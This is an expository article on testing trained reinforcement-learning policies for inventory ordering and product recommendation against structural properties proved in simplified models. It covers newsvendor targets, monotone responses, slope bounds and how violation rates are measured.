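# Checking a Trained Reinforcement-Learning Policy Against Properties Derived from a Simplified Model

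## What is being compared: a trained policy and a simplified model

In reinforcement learning, a program improves a decision rule by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The rule is often a neural network, which can perform well even though nobody can tell how it will act by inspecting its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. One way to examine such a rule is to solve a simplified version of the problem by proof, work out how a good decision-maker behaves in it, and test whether the trained network behaves the same way. This method suits inventory management, which involves deciding how much stock to hold, because theorists have been proving results about good ordering rules since the 1950s.

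In *Closing the Loop*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to restock an online shop and recommend products to its customers. They reported that the networks behaved much as a simplified model of the shop had predicted, and made the ambitious claim that such agreement offers "an interpretable basis for understanding and validating the otherwise black-box decision processes". Understanding a decision rule means grasping how or why it produces its decisions, while validating it means gathering grounds for relying on it. Researchers can do one without the other. Whether agreement with a simplified model achieves both depends on what they compare.

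### A shop that orders stock

A shop that decides each morning how much of one product to order illustrates every part of the problem. The Amazon researchers Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) describe the simplest version in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, in which the order arrives immediately, before any customers, and anyone who finds the shelf empty buys elsewhere.

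The *state* is the information on which the shop decides. Here it consists of the stock on the shelf, y, together with recent demand and the product's price and costs. The *action* is the size of the order, q. Chance then determines the day's demand, d, and the stock changes accordingly:

next stock = max(y + q − d, 0)

The *reward* is the day's profit:

reward = p × units sold − c × units ordered − b × sales missed − h × units left over

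In this formula, p is the selling price, c is the purchase cost, b is the penalty for each customer the shop can't serve, and h is the cost of keeping a unit until the next day. Suppose p is 10, c is 4, and b and h are both 1. A shop with 3 units on the shelf orders 5 more, and customers ask for 6. It sells 6 and keeps 2, for a reward of 60 − 20 − 2 = 38. If it had ordered nothing, it would have sold 3 and missed 3 sales, for a reward of 30 − 3 = 27, and it would have opened the next morning with an empty shelf. The problem is hard because today's order affects tomorrow's profit as well as today's.

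A *Markov decision process* is the mathematical description of a problem of this kind. Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, lists its parts: the possible states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state, the cost or reward of each step, a starting point, and a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, the earlier history makes no difference to what happens next. A poor choice of state breaks this assumption. If deliveries take three days, for example, the state must include more than the stock on the shelf, because tomorrow's stock also depends on what the shop ordered earlier in the week. Jiang and colleagues therefore add goods in transit to the state of their shop, or give the network a memory of past observations.

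A *policy* is a rule that turns the current state into an action. One example is "Raise the stock to 8 units, and order nothing if there are already more." Inventory theorists call this type of policy, which restocks to a fixed target, a *base-stock policy*. A neural network that takes in the state and outputs an order is also a policy. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over the whole period that matters to the shop.

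### From trial and error to a black box

When the problem is small and the shop knows the probability of each level of demand, a computer can find the best policy exactly. QuantEcon's *Inventory Management via Q-Learning*, an online lecture, uses the example of a shop that can store 20 units, pays a fixed charge for every order and receives its goods at the start of the next period. The exact method, dynamic programming, gives each stock level a value, which is the highest expected sum of immediate profit and the discounted value of the next stock level. The computer recalculates these values until they stop changing, which took 623 rounds in the lecture's example.

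Reinforcement learning needs less information. Dynamic programming requires the transition probabilities and the reward function, as Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, explains, while reinforcement learning works from samples, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The learning method in the QuantEcon lecture keeps a table with one entry for each of the 231 allowed pairs of stock level and order. Each entry estimates the long-run profit from placing that order at that stock level, and after every period the program revises one entry:

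new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit just received + β × best entry at the next stock level)

Here α sets how far the entry moves and β is the discount factor. The program usually places the order with the highest entry, but occasionally places a random one to collect evidence about the alternatives. The resulting policy was poor after 10,000 periods, but after 5 million its stock followed nearly the same pattern as under the exact solution, declining gradually until one large order replenished it.

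In a shop this small there is little need for an indirect check, since anyone can compare the learned policy with the best one entry by entry. Large retailers don't know the best policy, and they can't store their own as a table. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that, as of October 2025, managed replenishment for every product Alibaba sells on Tmall, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Its state includes the product's category, profit margin and delivery time, upcoming promotions, the season, recent social media trends and the shipments already on their way.

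A neural network replaces the table. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results to the next layer. Training changes the weights to raise the total reward. Maggiar and colleagues ran their network on 40,000 simulated products for 100 periods each, calculated how the total reward would respond to a small change in each weight, and shifted the weights in the direction that would increase the reward. They repeated this over 1,000 passes through the products.

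The trained policy is easy to run, but its rules can't be read from its weights. In the network that Jiang and colleagues trained to recommend products, adjacent layers of 384 units have 147,456 weights between them. No single weight stands for a rule such as "order less when the shelf is full"; if the network follows that rule, it does so through the combined effect of many weights. Practitioners therefore call such a policy a black box. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) describes a software assistant that presents a black-box neural ordering policy to a manager as an "on-demand expert", which supplies an order quantity for any combination of stock and incoming deliveries. A manager who wants something more intuitive gets a two-number rule instead and is told how much more it costs. In the paper's example, ordering up to 11 units once stock has fallen to 2 costs 20.5% more than following the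 neural policy.

Some designs make the network's output easier to interpret. Xie and colleagues have their network produce a target stock level, and a fixed formula then subtracts the stock the shop already has. The policy may not behave like a base-stock policy, though, because the network computes the target from a state that includes the current stock and could in principle learn to cancel the subtraction. Anyone who wants to know how the policy responds to stock still has to test it.

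### The simplified model and the structural check

The word "model" causes confusion because the fields involved use it differently. Rawat observes that econometricians use it to mean a set of falsifiable restrictions on how the world works, while reinforcement-learning researchers use it to mean a simulator that a program can call. A *simplified model* is closer to the econometrician's sense. It is a reduced version of the decision problem, small enough that its best decisions can be analysed by proof. Simulators also simplify; Alibaba's, for example, assumes fixed delivery times and allows orders of a fraction of a unit. But it is meant to generate experience for training, and it is still far too complicated to derive its best policy by proof.

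For the shop, a simplified model might keep one product, instant delivery, and demand that follows the same probabilities every day. In that model the best policy is a base-stock policy. If the target is y*, then:

best order = max(y* − y, 0)

A *structural property* is a general feature of the best policy, proved in a simplified model. It can be a direction of response, a bound, a threshold or a functional form. Several follow from the formula above. The order never rises as stock rises. This is a *monotone response*, meaning that the action moves in only one direction, or stays the same, as one input rises and the others stay fixed. One extra unit of stock never cuts the order by more than one unit, and the order is zero when stock is above y*.

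Such properties are useful because they can often be derived when the best policy cannot. According to Maggiar and colleagues, theorists can derive only structural information in most inventory settings, typically monotonicity. For example, if deliveries take time and customers do not wait for out-of-stock items, a base-stock policy is no longer the best, but the order should still fall as stock rises, by no more than one unit for each extra unit of stock. *Deep Learning for Perishable Inventory Systems with Human Knowledge* (2026) warns, however, that small changes in modelling assumptions can fundamentally alter the structure of the best policy. A property therefore carries over to the full problem only as far as the assumptions behind its proof, or some substitute for them, still hold there.

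A *structural check* tests whether a trained policy's behaviour has a particular structural property. Even if the policy is a black box, a researcher can supply any state and record the action. To check that orders fall as stock rises, the researcher fixes the product, its costs and its sales history, feeds in a series of stock levels, and compares the resulting orders.

### Score and behaviour

The usual test of a policy is its score, which is the average reward it collects when it runs. A structural check tests how the policy behaves, and a policy can do well on either test while failing the other. Two invented policies for the shop illustrate this.

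| Stock before ordering | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order under policy A | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Order under policy B | 8 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose both policies raise the stock to exactly 8 whenever it is below that level. A shop that opens with 8 units or fewer will never hold more than 8, so it never reaches the column where the policies differ. Their scores are therefore identical, however long the test runs. A structural check that includes a stock of 12 catches policy B immediately, because B orders more at 12 units than at 8.

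Real networks also show that having the expected property and performing well are separate. In a version of the shop with delivery delays, the policy that Maggiar and colleagues trained earned slightly more than two standard ordering rules, yet its orders did not always fall as stock rose. In the shop with instant delivery, a network trained on as few as three products appeared to follow the base-stock pattern, but its policy was not very good. A policy can reduce its orders at the right rate as stock rises and still order up to the wrong level. To check the level, a researcher needs the policy's score or a known best policy.

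### Finding faults, building trust, explaining

Researchers put structural checks to three uses, and the uses demand different things of the evidence.

Finding faults is the least demanding use of the comparison. Rawat points out that reinforcement-learning methods can settle on an inferior policy without any diagnostic sign, and a score reflects only the *visited states*, the situations a policy meets when it runs. Maggiar and colleagues attribute their policy's irregular orders partly to training that concentrated on a small region of stock levels and gave the network little information about the rest. The irregularities cost almost nothing while conditions stayed steady, but they could become expensive if a shift in demand or supply moved the shop to stock levels that training had rarely covered. One pair of states in which more stock leads to a larger order is enough to start an investigation.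 The researcher must still establish that the property holds in the full problem, since otherwise the fault may lie in the simplified model.

Deciding whether to trust a policy is a broader judgement. Maggiar and colleagues argue from an industrial point of view that business partners will hesitate to adopt a policy that breaks a rule as simple as buying less when stock is high. Jiang and colleagues likewise expect agreement with theory to help practitioners build confidence. The concern is practical, because earlier research cited in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* found that store managers often depart from the orders that automated systems recommend. But people can become more confident in a policy than the evidence justifies. For example, Policy B in the table would pass any check that stopped at 8 units.

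Explaining a policy is the disputed use of the check. A person who learns that a network raises stock to a target can predict its next order and say which facts the order depends on, which is much of what people ask of an explanation. But the check records only inputs and outputs, and a network might place the right orders through a computation that doesn't resemble the reasoning in the proof. The disagreement is also partly about terminology. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Neural Additive Models for Inventory Management* (2023), for example, reserves "interpretable" for models whose architecture lets people inspect their decisions. As a working definition, interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand a policy's decisions well enough to anticipate them, whether that understanding comes from the policy's behaviour or its internal computation.

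## Deriving testable properties from a simplified model

Most structural properties come from comparing the gain from one more unit with its cost. In the shop with instant delivery, this comparison fully determines the best policy. When deliveries take time, or the shop makes a second decision alongside the order, the comparison usually gives only the direction in which the best decision changes and bounds on that decision.

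### The target stock level

The shop described earlier has a selling price of 10, a purchase cost of 4, a penalty of 1 for each missed sale and a holding cost of 1. In this example, demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 9. If the shop stocks one unit too few, it misses a profit of 6 and pays the penalty of 1, so the *underage cost* is c_u = p − c + b = 7. If it stocks one unit too many, it pays 1 to keep the unit but recovers the purchase cost by ordering one fewer the next day, so the *overage cost* is c_o = h = 1.

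The shop should keep adding units while the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. The eighth unit sells if demand is 8 or 9, which has a probability of 2/9. Its expected gain is 7 × 2/9 = 1.56, and its expected loss is 1 × 7/9 = 0.78. For the ninth unit the gain is 0.78 and the loss is 0.89, so the shop should stop at 8.

When stock and demand can take any value, the gain and the loss balance exactly at the target y*. This gives the formula that Maggiar and colleagues use as their benchmark:

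F(y*) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

Here F(y) is the probability that demand is no higher than y. The ratio for this shop is 7/8, or 0.875. With whole units, the target is the lowest stock level at which F reaches this ratio. F(7) is 0.78 and F(8) is 0.89, so the target is again 8. Inventory theorists call this the newsvendor formula, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

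The base-stock policy follows because the value of having 8 units on the shelf doesn't depend on how many of them arrived today. A shop with 3 units should order 5, and a shop with 7 should order 1. Above 8, every extra unit loses money on average, so the shop should order nothing. The target is best every day because a shop that starts at or below 8 never opens above 8 and can always use a leftover unit in place of a new one.

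This argument assumes instant delivery, the same demand probabilities every day and costs proportional to the number of units. Some changes to the model change the target but not the form of the policy. For example, if the shop had to throw away unsold units, the overage cost would be 5, the ratio would fall to 7/12 and the target would drop to 6.

A fixed charge for every order does change the form. Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023) explain in *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization* that such charges lead to policies that reorder only after stock has run well down. For example, the two-number rule mentioned earlier restocks to 11 units once stock has fallen to 2, so it orders 9 units at a stock of 2 and none at a stock of 3. The order still never rises with stock, but one extra unit of stock can reduce it by 9.

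### Finding the direction of a response

*Monotone comparative statics* is a set of methods for proving which way the best decision moves when conditions change, without computing that decision. The lecture notes *Monotonicity of value function and optimal policies* (2023) credit the general theory to Topkis and follow Puterman's textbook in applying it to Markov decision processes.

Suppose the advantage of a large action over a small one never shrinks as some condition rises. If the large action is worth choosing when the condition is low, it must also be worth choosing when the condition is high, so the best action never falls as the condition rises. If the advantage shrinks instead, the best action never rises. For example, a shop's best order never rises as its stock rises, because five more units are worth less to a shop with a full shelf than to one with an empty shelf.

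The argument also limits how much the order q responds to the opening stock y. Let z = y + q be the stock after ordering. As y rises, the shop can no longer choose a low z but gains no reason to prefer one, so the best z never falls. If the order also never rises, each extra unit of opening stock reduces it by between zero and one unit. *L♮-convexity and its applications in operations* (Chen, 2017) surveys a property of cost functions that implies both results, even when the state has many components.

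Over many days, the argument must also cover the effect of today's action on later costs. The lecture notes illustrate this with a machine that wears out. Its condition runs from 0 (new) to 10 (worst). Running it for a period costs twice its condition number, and replacing it costs 20. The best policy has a threshold, running the machine up to a certain level of wear and replacing it beyond that, if three conditions hold:

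- Whichever action the owner takes, a more worn machine costs at least as much as a less worn one.
- More wear today makes heavy wear tomorrow more likely.
- The case for replacement, including its effect on future costs, never weakens as wear increases.

The proof works backwards from the last period, showing that if the future cost from one period onwards rises with wear, so does the future cost from the period before. It establishes that a threshold exists for any pattern of random wear, but finding the threshold still takes a calculation. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so if one of them fails, the best policy may still have a threshold, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

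### Delivery delays and lost sales

If deliveries take a fixed time and customers wait for out-of-stock items, a base-stock policy is still optimal. The shop adds up the units on the shelf and in transit, subtracts what it owes to waiting customers, and orders enough to raise the total to a target. But Alvo and colleagues cite an estimate that only 9–22% of customers in physical stores are inclined to postpone a purchase when an item is out of stock. *The Near-Myopic Nature of the Lagged-Proportional-Cost Inventory Problem with Lost Sales* (Morton, 1971) identifies delayed delivery combined with lost sales as an important exception to the rule that base-stock policies are optimal.

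For example, suppose exactly three customers come each day and an order takes two days to arrive. A shop with 6 units on the shelf and none in transit will sell 3 today and 3 tomorrow. Its shelf will be empty when today's order arrives, so it should order 3. Suppose instead that the shelf is empty and 6 units arrive tomorrow. The shop loses today's customers, sells 3 units tomorrow and has 3 left for the following day, so it should order nothing. A base-stock policy would place the same order in both cases because the total is 6 in both. That would be correct if customers waited, because tomorrow's delivery would go to three waiting customers and three new ones, and the shop would need 3 more units either way.

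Theorists have nevertheless proved limits on how the best order responds in this setting. Morton derived the early results in *Bounds on the Solution of the Lagged Optimal Inventory Equation* (1969), and Zipkin (2008), in *On the Structure of Lost-Sales Inventory Models*, found an approach that is easier to work with and added new bounds. Let "slope" mean the change in the best order for each extra unit in one part of the stock. Then:

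−1 ≤ slope for the newest order in transit ≤ … ≤ slope for the oldest order in transit ≤ slope for stock on the shelf ≤ 0

The outer limits, −1 and 0, are the ones mentioned earlier. The inequalities between them also rank the reductions, which are largest for the most recent orders.

The shop with three customers a day also shows where the ranking comes from. If its shelf is empty and 4 units arrive tomorrow, it will have 1 left when today's order arrives, so it should order 2. With an extra unit on the shelf, the best order would still be 2, because that unit would sell today to a customer who would otherwise have left. With an extra unit in tomorrow's delivery, the best order would fall to 1, because that unit would still be there when today's order arrived. The best order therefore has a slope of 0 for stock on the shelf and −1 for stock in transit, the two extremes that the inequalities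 permit. With random demand, a unit on the shelf may or may not sell before today's order arrives, so its slope can lie between these values. *On the Optimal Policy Structure in Serial Inventory Systems with Lost Sales* derives bounds of the same type for supply chains with several stages.

### How much each property pins down

These properties differ greatly in how many policies they rule out. The table shows what each property still allows for a policy that orders 8 units when the shelf is empty, considering only whole-number orders at stock levels from 0 to 8.

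| Property | Possible orders at a stock of 4 | Number of possible policies |
|---|---|---|
| Every order lies between 0 and 8 | 0 to 8 | 43,046,721 |
| The order also never rises with stock | 0 to 8 | 12,870 |
| The order also falls by at most one unit per unit of stock | 4 to 8 | 256 |
| Base-stock policy | 4 | 1 |

The limit on the slope rules out most of the policies that satisfy the monotone response alone, but it leaves 256. It also weakens as the gap between stock levels grows. At a stock of 4, it excludes any order below 4, but at a stock of 8 it permits any order from 0 to 8. A base-stock policy allows only one order at each stock level.

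One of the 256 policies orders 8 units regardless of stock. Its slope is zero everywhere, so it satisfies every slope inequality, even though it would be a terrible policy in the shop with instant delivery, where stock would pile up without limit whenever demand averaged less than 8. With lost sales and long delays, however, such a policy can be close to optimal. Xin and Goldberg (2014), in *Optimality gap of constant-order policies decays exponentially in the lead time*, proved that the performance gap between a well-chosen constant-order policy and the optimal policy shrinks exponentially as the delivery time grows. The inequalities for lost sales therefore have to be loose enough to allow a policy that ignores the state.

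The table takes the order at zero stock as given. Only the newsvendor formula can determine what that order should be, and it requires the costs and the demand probabilities. Without exact values, we can still use theory to predict the direction in which the target changes. Maggiar and colleagues note that the target rises with the selling price and falls with the purchase cost. The target may also stay the same. In the shop with a target of 8, raising the purchase cost from 4 to 6 leaves the target unchanged, while raising it to 8 lowers the target to 7.

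### How changed assumptions break the properties

The base-stock policy is no longer optimal when goods are perishable, even if delivery is instant. If a product lasts two days, yesterday's unit can serve a customer today but not tomorrow, so it only partly replaces a fresh unit. A shop holding one more old unit should therefore often reduce its order by less than one. The looser inequalities still hold. According to Chen, the best order falls as stock of any age rises, by at most one unit for each extra unit in stock, and it falls most when the extra unit is fresh. The result extends to a shop that also sets its price, where the best price falls as stock rises and the units closest to expiry lower it most. That extension needs further assumptions about demand and revenue, including that extra demand is worth more when the shop has more stock to meet it.

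A change in how deliveries arrive can reverse a property. Wang (2026), in *Stochastic Leadtimes and Order Crossover*, studies delivery times that vary independently, so an order placed today may arrive before one placed yesterday. Customers in this model wait when stock runs out, but base-stock ordering may still not be optimal, because an order in transit may arrive too late to help. Wang's definition of stock includes orders in transit that are certain to arrive no later than the earliest a new order could. When the longest delivery time exceeds the shortest by two periods, an extra unit of stock reduces the best order at least as much as an extra unit in transit does. With lost sales and fixed delays, the newest units in transit have the larger effect.

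When delivery times vary by three or four periods, Wang's ranking fails for the most recent order in some states that the best policy visits. The best policy would then fail a structural check that relied on the simpler case.

Even when the optimal policy loses an exact property, a policy that keeps the property may cost only slightly more. Across 405 of Wang's test cases, base-stock ordering cost an average of 2.04% more than the best policy. Maggiar and colleagues also report that numerical studies of perishable goods have found base-stock policies to be close to optimal.

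### Orders and recommendations

The simplest model in which Jiang and colleagues study orders and recommendations together has two products and a single period. Each product i starts with a willingness R0_i, which represents how inclined the customer is to buy it. The shop chooses a recommendation intensity α_i between 0 and 1, which raises willingness towards an upper limit R̄:

R_i = R0_i + (R̄ − R0_i) × α_i

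The customer buys one of the two products, and the probability of choosing product 1 is:

γ_1 = e^R_1 / (e^R_1 + e^R_2)

The shop earns p for each sale. It pays h for each leftover unit, b for each missed sale, and r × α_i for recommending product i. It pays nothing to buy its stock.

Proposition 1 describes how much to order when the recommendations are fixed. A stronger recommendation for a product increases its best order and decreases the best order for the other product. The proof uses a version of the newsvendor argument that the shop should stock a unit if the probability of selling it is at least h/(p + h + b). With only one customer, the best order for each product is either 0 or 1, so it changes at most once as the recommendation gets stronger.

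Proposition 2 holds the stock fixed and asks what to recommend. The answer depends on two comparisons between the products. *Relative marketing profitability* (RMP) measures how much the shop gains by steering the customer towards product 1:

RMP = (p + h + b) × (max(1 − q_2, 0) − max(1 − q_1, 0))

It is high when product 1 is in stock and product 2 isn't. *Relative marketing efficiency* (RME) is R0_2 − R0_1, so it is higher when product 1 has more room for its willingness to grow. The proposition also uses ζ = r/(R̄ − R0_1), the cost of raising product 1's willingness by one unit. The shop should recommend product 1 if:

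RMP × e^RME / (1 + e^RME)² > ζ

The best intensity is then:

α_1 = min{ (ζ/r) × [2 artanh √(1 − 4ζ/RMP) + RME], 1 }

Here artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which is zero at zero and increases with its input. Recommending both products is never best, because the two recommendations would compete for the same customer.

For example, suppose p + h + b = 15, r = 4 and R̄ = 3, and both products start with a willingness of 1. Then RME is 0 and ζ is 2, so the shop should recommend product 1 only if RMP exceeds 8.

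- If the shop has one unit of product 1 and none of product 2, RMP is 15. The formula gives an intensity of artanh √(7/15), or about 0.83.
- If it has one unit of product 1 and half a unit of product 2, RMP is 7.5. The best intensity is zero.

The shop thus adjusts its recommendations to the difference in stock, but only after that difference passes a threshold. With one unit of product 1 in stock, the shop should start recommending product 1 when the stock of product 2 drops below about 0.47.

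Under Proposition 2, the best intensity also rises with RMP and RME within the regions the proposition covers. The direction can reverse in another region between them, where the paper has no formula for the boundary. Suppose the stocks are 1 and 1/3, so that RMP is 10, and the other numbers stay the same. Raising product 2's starting willingness from 1 to 2 increases the best intensity for product 1 from 0.48 to 0.98. Raising it to 3 reduces the best intensity to zero, because even a full recommendation would then cost 4 and lift product 1's purchase probability only from 0.12 to 0.50, a gain worth 3.8. A check that required the intensity to keep rising would wrongly count this drop as a fault.

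### Choosing both decisions at once

Propositions 1 and 2 each describe how one decision should respond when the other is fixed. Jiang and colleagues combine them to describe synchronised adjustment, in which orders and recommendations rise and fall together. But a shop that controls both decisions may have no reason to change either. Jiang and colleagues describe the joint optimum as analytically intractable even in this small model, but it is easy to find for some numerical values. The following calculation does not appear in their paper.

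Suppose p = 10, h = 1 and b = 4, which add up to the 15 used above, and the other numbers stay the same. Even if the shop recommends product 1 as strongly as possible, the customer chooses product 2 with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. That is above the stocking threshold of 1/15, or about 0.07, so the shop should stock product 2 anyway. The same reasoning applies to product 1, so the best order is one unit of each, whatever the shop recommends.

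With both products in stock, the shop earns the same amount whichever one the customer chooses, so a recommendation adds a cost and gains nothing. The best joint decision is to stock both products and recommend neither, for a profit of 10 − 1 = 9. Stocking only product 1 and recommending it at the best intensity of 0.83 would earn about 4.3.

Both propositions still hold, but the best policy no longer adjusts the two decisions together when the price changes. Raising the price from 10 to 20, for example, would change neither decision. To see the responses that the propositions describe, an observer would have to fix one decision at different values and record the best choice of the other.

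The result depends partly on stock costing nothing to buy in this model, which makes it cheap to hold a spare unit. If each unit instead costs 8 to buy and sells for 20, stocking both products earns 3, while stocking one and recommending it at full intensity earns about 5. The shop then orders and recommends the same product, as synchronised adjustment would suggest.

### Adjusting over two days

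Jiang and colleagues study timing with a second model, which has one product, two days, instant delivery and customers who wait. Part of the willingness to buy that a recommendation creates on the first day lasts into the second, and the probability of a purchase on day t is 1/(1 + e^−R_t). They prove two propositions, each of which again holds something fixed and requires a sufficiently high price.

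Proposition 3 (*demand smoothing*) fixes the total order over the two days and assumes that p ≥ b × e^R̄ − h. If the shop moves more of the order to the first day, the best recommendation intensity on that day rises relative to the second, because the shop uses recommendations to bring demand forward to when the goods are available. Proposition 4 (*adaptive ordering*) fixes the total willingness over the two days and assumes that p ≥ h + b²/h. If willingness shifts towards one day, the best order for that day rises relative to the other.

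The price conditions can be hard to meet. With h = 1, b = 4 and R̄ = 3, Proposition 3 requires a price of at least 79.3 and Proposition 4 requires at least 17, so the price of 10 used above satisfies neither. The paper calls the condition in Proposition 4 mild, but the minimum price grows with the square of the penalty for a missed sale. When a condition fails, the pattern may still appear, but the proof no longer supports it. The proof of Proposition 3, for instance, needs the price condition only when the two orders add up to one unit.

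Even when the condition holds, an optimal policy may show no adaptive ordering. According to the thresholds in the proof of Proposition 4, a shop with these costs should order a unit on the first day if the probability of a purchase that day exceeds 1/5. At a price of 17, it should order two units in total if the product of the two days' purchase probabilities is at least 1/22. Each probability is assumed to be at least 1/2, so both thresholds are always met, and the best plan is one unit per day however willingness shifts between the days. A trained policy that never adapted its orders to the recommendations could therefore be optimal.

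## Measuring whether a trained policy has the property

To test a trained policy against a theorem, a researcher has to decide which states to try, which input to change and how to count the failures. The same policy can pass or fail depending on these decisions. Suppose a network has learned to order for the shop with instant delivery, and it places these orders:

| Stock before ordering | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
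|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Change from one level lower | – | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | +1 |

At stock levels from 0 to 6, the policy raises the stock to 8, as the best policy does. Above 6, its orders become irregular.

### Property, sign and tolerance

Before looking at any orders, the researcher should write down the property, including the sign of the expected response and the conditions under which the theorem holds. For this shop, a monotone response requires every change in the bottom row to be zero or negative, while the tighter slope limit requires every change to lie between −1 and 0. The conditions matter because some theorems cover only part of the problem. In the earlier example, the proof for adaptive ordering requires a price of at least 17, so orders for a product that sells for 10 don't test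 that theorem.

Networks usually output fractions, so the researcher also needs a tolerance, which is the largest breach to ignore. A base-stock policy has a slope of exactly −1, which is the limit, so a network that imitates one almost perfectly, with slopes between −0.98 and −1.02, would break the limit about half the time. With a tolerance of 0.05 units per step, those breaches would not count, but every breach in the table still would. With a tolerance of one full unit, none of them would count, and a researcher who chose that tolerance after seeing the orders could report that the policy passed.

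Automatic tuning carries the same risk. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with MDPMORPH* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that adjusts each tolerance so that the original policy never fails and deliberately damaged copies of it fail as often as possible. Because this tuning guarantees that the original policy passes, Li and colleagues restrict the tuned tolerances to testing later versions of the same policy.

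### Choosing the states

Testing on visited states finds the faults that already affect profit. Testing on a uniform grid gives every stock level the same weight, so it also finds faults that would matter only if conditions changed.

The states a policy visits depend partly on where its runs begin. Maggiar and colleagues start their test runs with no stock and discard the first 20 periods, so that the starting point has little effect on the average. When training a policy that could also return goods to the supplier, they instead began runs with up to 20 times the average demand in stock, because a shop that starts empty would hardly ever hold enough surplus to return any.

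Testing a full grid of states soon becomes impractical. With a delivery time of six periods, the policy has six stock inputs, and ten levels of each make a million combinations for one product on one day. Maggiar and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices instead. For a delivery time of five periods, they varied the stock on the shelf and the next delivery, and set all later deliveries to zero. These slices are easy to read, but the policy would rarely meet such states, because a shop that orders regularly nearly always has more goods on the way. A good compromise is to start from visited states, change one input at a time, and record how far it can move before the property fails.

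Random exploration can also find unusual states to test. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) tested policies for simple games on a pool of states collected by random walks from known states. They added a new state only if it differed enough from every state already in the pool. In a spacecraft-landing game, purely random actions often led to states from which no policy could recover. When the policy guided some of the walks, the average number of faults found rose from 22.5 to 59.1.

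### Varying one input

The simplest way to measure a response is to raise one input in steps, as in the stock test described earlier, but steps that are too large can miss faults. Raising the stock level in steps of two misses every fault in the policy in the table, whether the test uses even or odd levels. Stock levels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 produce orders of 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1, and the odd levels produce orders of 7, 5, 3, 3 and 2. Both sequences satisfy monotonicity and the slope limit.

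A derivative needs no step size because it measures the slope at a single point. The software that trains neural networks can calculate it with little extra computation. But a derivative can't detect a jump further along, and if the shop rounds its orders to whole units, the derivative of the rounded order is zero almost everywhere. For a policy that places whole-number orders, a sweep in steps of one unit measures how the shop's orders will actually change.

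Some inputs can't realistically change on their own. In a real shop, high stock tends to follow weak sales, and recent sales are also inputs to the network. Raising the stock while leaving strong sales in place therefore produces a combination that may have been rare in training. The sweep is still the right test of the theorem, which concerns the effect of stock with everything else fixed. But a violation at such a combination may have little effect on profit, so the researcher should report how often these combinations occur.

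A more serious mistake is to change one input when the definition of the state requires several to change together. For perishable goods, Maggiar and colleagues describe the stock by running totals: the number of units with one day left, the number with two days or less, and so on. Adding a unit with one day left raises every total, whereas raising only the first total replaces a unit that has two days left with one that has one day left. Because fresh stock lowers the best order more than old stock does, this replacement should leave the order unchanged or raise it. A tester who expected the order to fall would record a fault in an optimal policy.

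### Recording the action

Many reinforcement-learning policies assign probabilities to the possible actions and choose at random according to them during training, but often behave differently in use. For example, in *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that decides which tasks may use a shared resource. It sometimes accepts or rejects tasks at random in training, but never in use. The test should therefore run the policy as it will be used and record its actions.

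If the policy will still choose actions randomly when deployed, comparing single actions can produce false alarms. Suppose the average order falls by one unit for each extra unit of stock, but every order includes independent random noise with a standard deviation of one unit. The difference between orders at neighbouring stock levels then has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and roughly 24% of steps will appear to break monotonicity. Averaging 100 orders at each stock level removes nearly all of these false alarms. Using the same random numbers at both stock levels removes all of them in this example, because the noise cancels.

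### Scoring the violations

Two of the nine steps in the table, from 6 to 7 and from 8 to 9, break monotonicity, so the violation rate is 22%. The slope limit also rules out the fall of two units between 7 and 8, which raises the rate to three in nine, or 33%.

These percentages depend on what the researcher counts. Comparing every pair of stock levels, instead of only neighbours, gives 45 comparisons, of which two (4%) break monotonicity. The policy is the same in both cases, so a violation rate is hard to interpret unless the report says what it is a percentage of.

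Weighting by visits changes the rate again. Suppose the shop opens with 5 units or fewer on 98% of days, so that 98% of visits fall on the first six steps. None of those steps breaks either property, so the visit-weighted violation rate is at most 2%. This rate describes the policy's behaviour under current conditions, while the 33% rate describes its behaviour across the whole range of stock. If a report gives only the visit-weighted rate, readers can't tell that the policy breaks the slope limit at every step above a stock of 6.

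A violation rate also treats a tiny breach like a large one. Maggiar and colleagues propose a score that squares the size of each breach. For the slope limit, the penalty at each step is:

penalty = max(0, slope)² + max(0, −1 − slope)²

The first term penalises orders that rise with stock, and the second penalises orders that fall too fast. (The paper's formulas for these two limits have their signs reversed, so the version here follows the inequality that the paper states elsewhere in words and symbols.) In the example, the three faulty steps have slopes of +1, −2 and +1. Each incurs a penalty of 1, so the total is 3 and the average over nine steps is 0.33. With the visit weights, the average is at most 0.02.

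The average penalty equals the violation rate here only because every violation is exactly one unit. A policy that orders 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 5, 4 and 3 has one violation in nine steps, a rise of 3 units. Its violation rate is 11%, but its average penalty is 3²/9, or 1, three times that of the original policy. A policy whose orders rose by 0.1 units at every step would have a violation rate of 100% and an average penalty of only 0.01. The rate and the penalty are best reported together.

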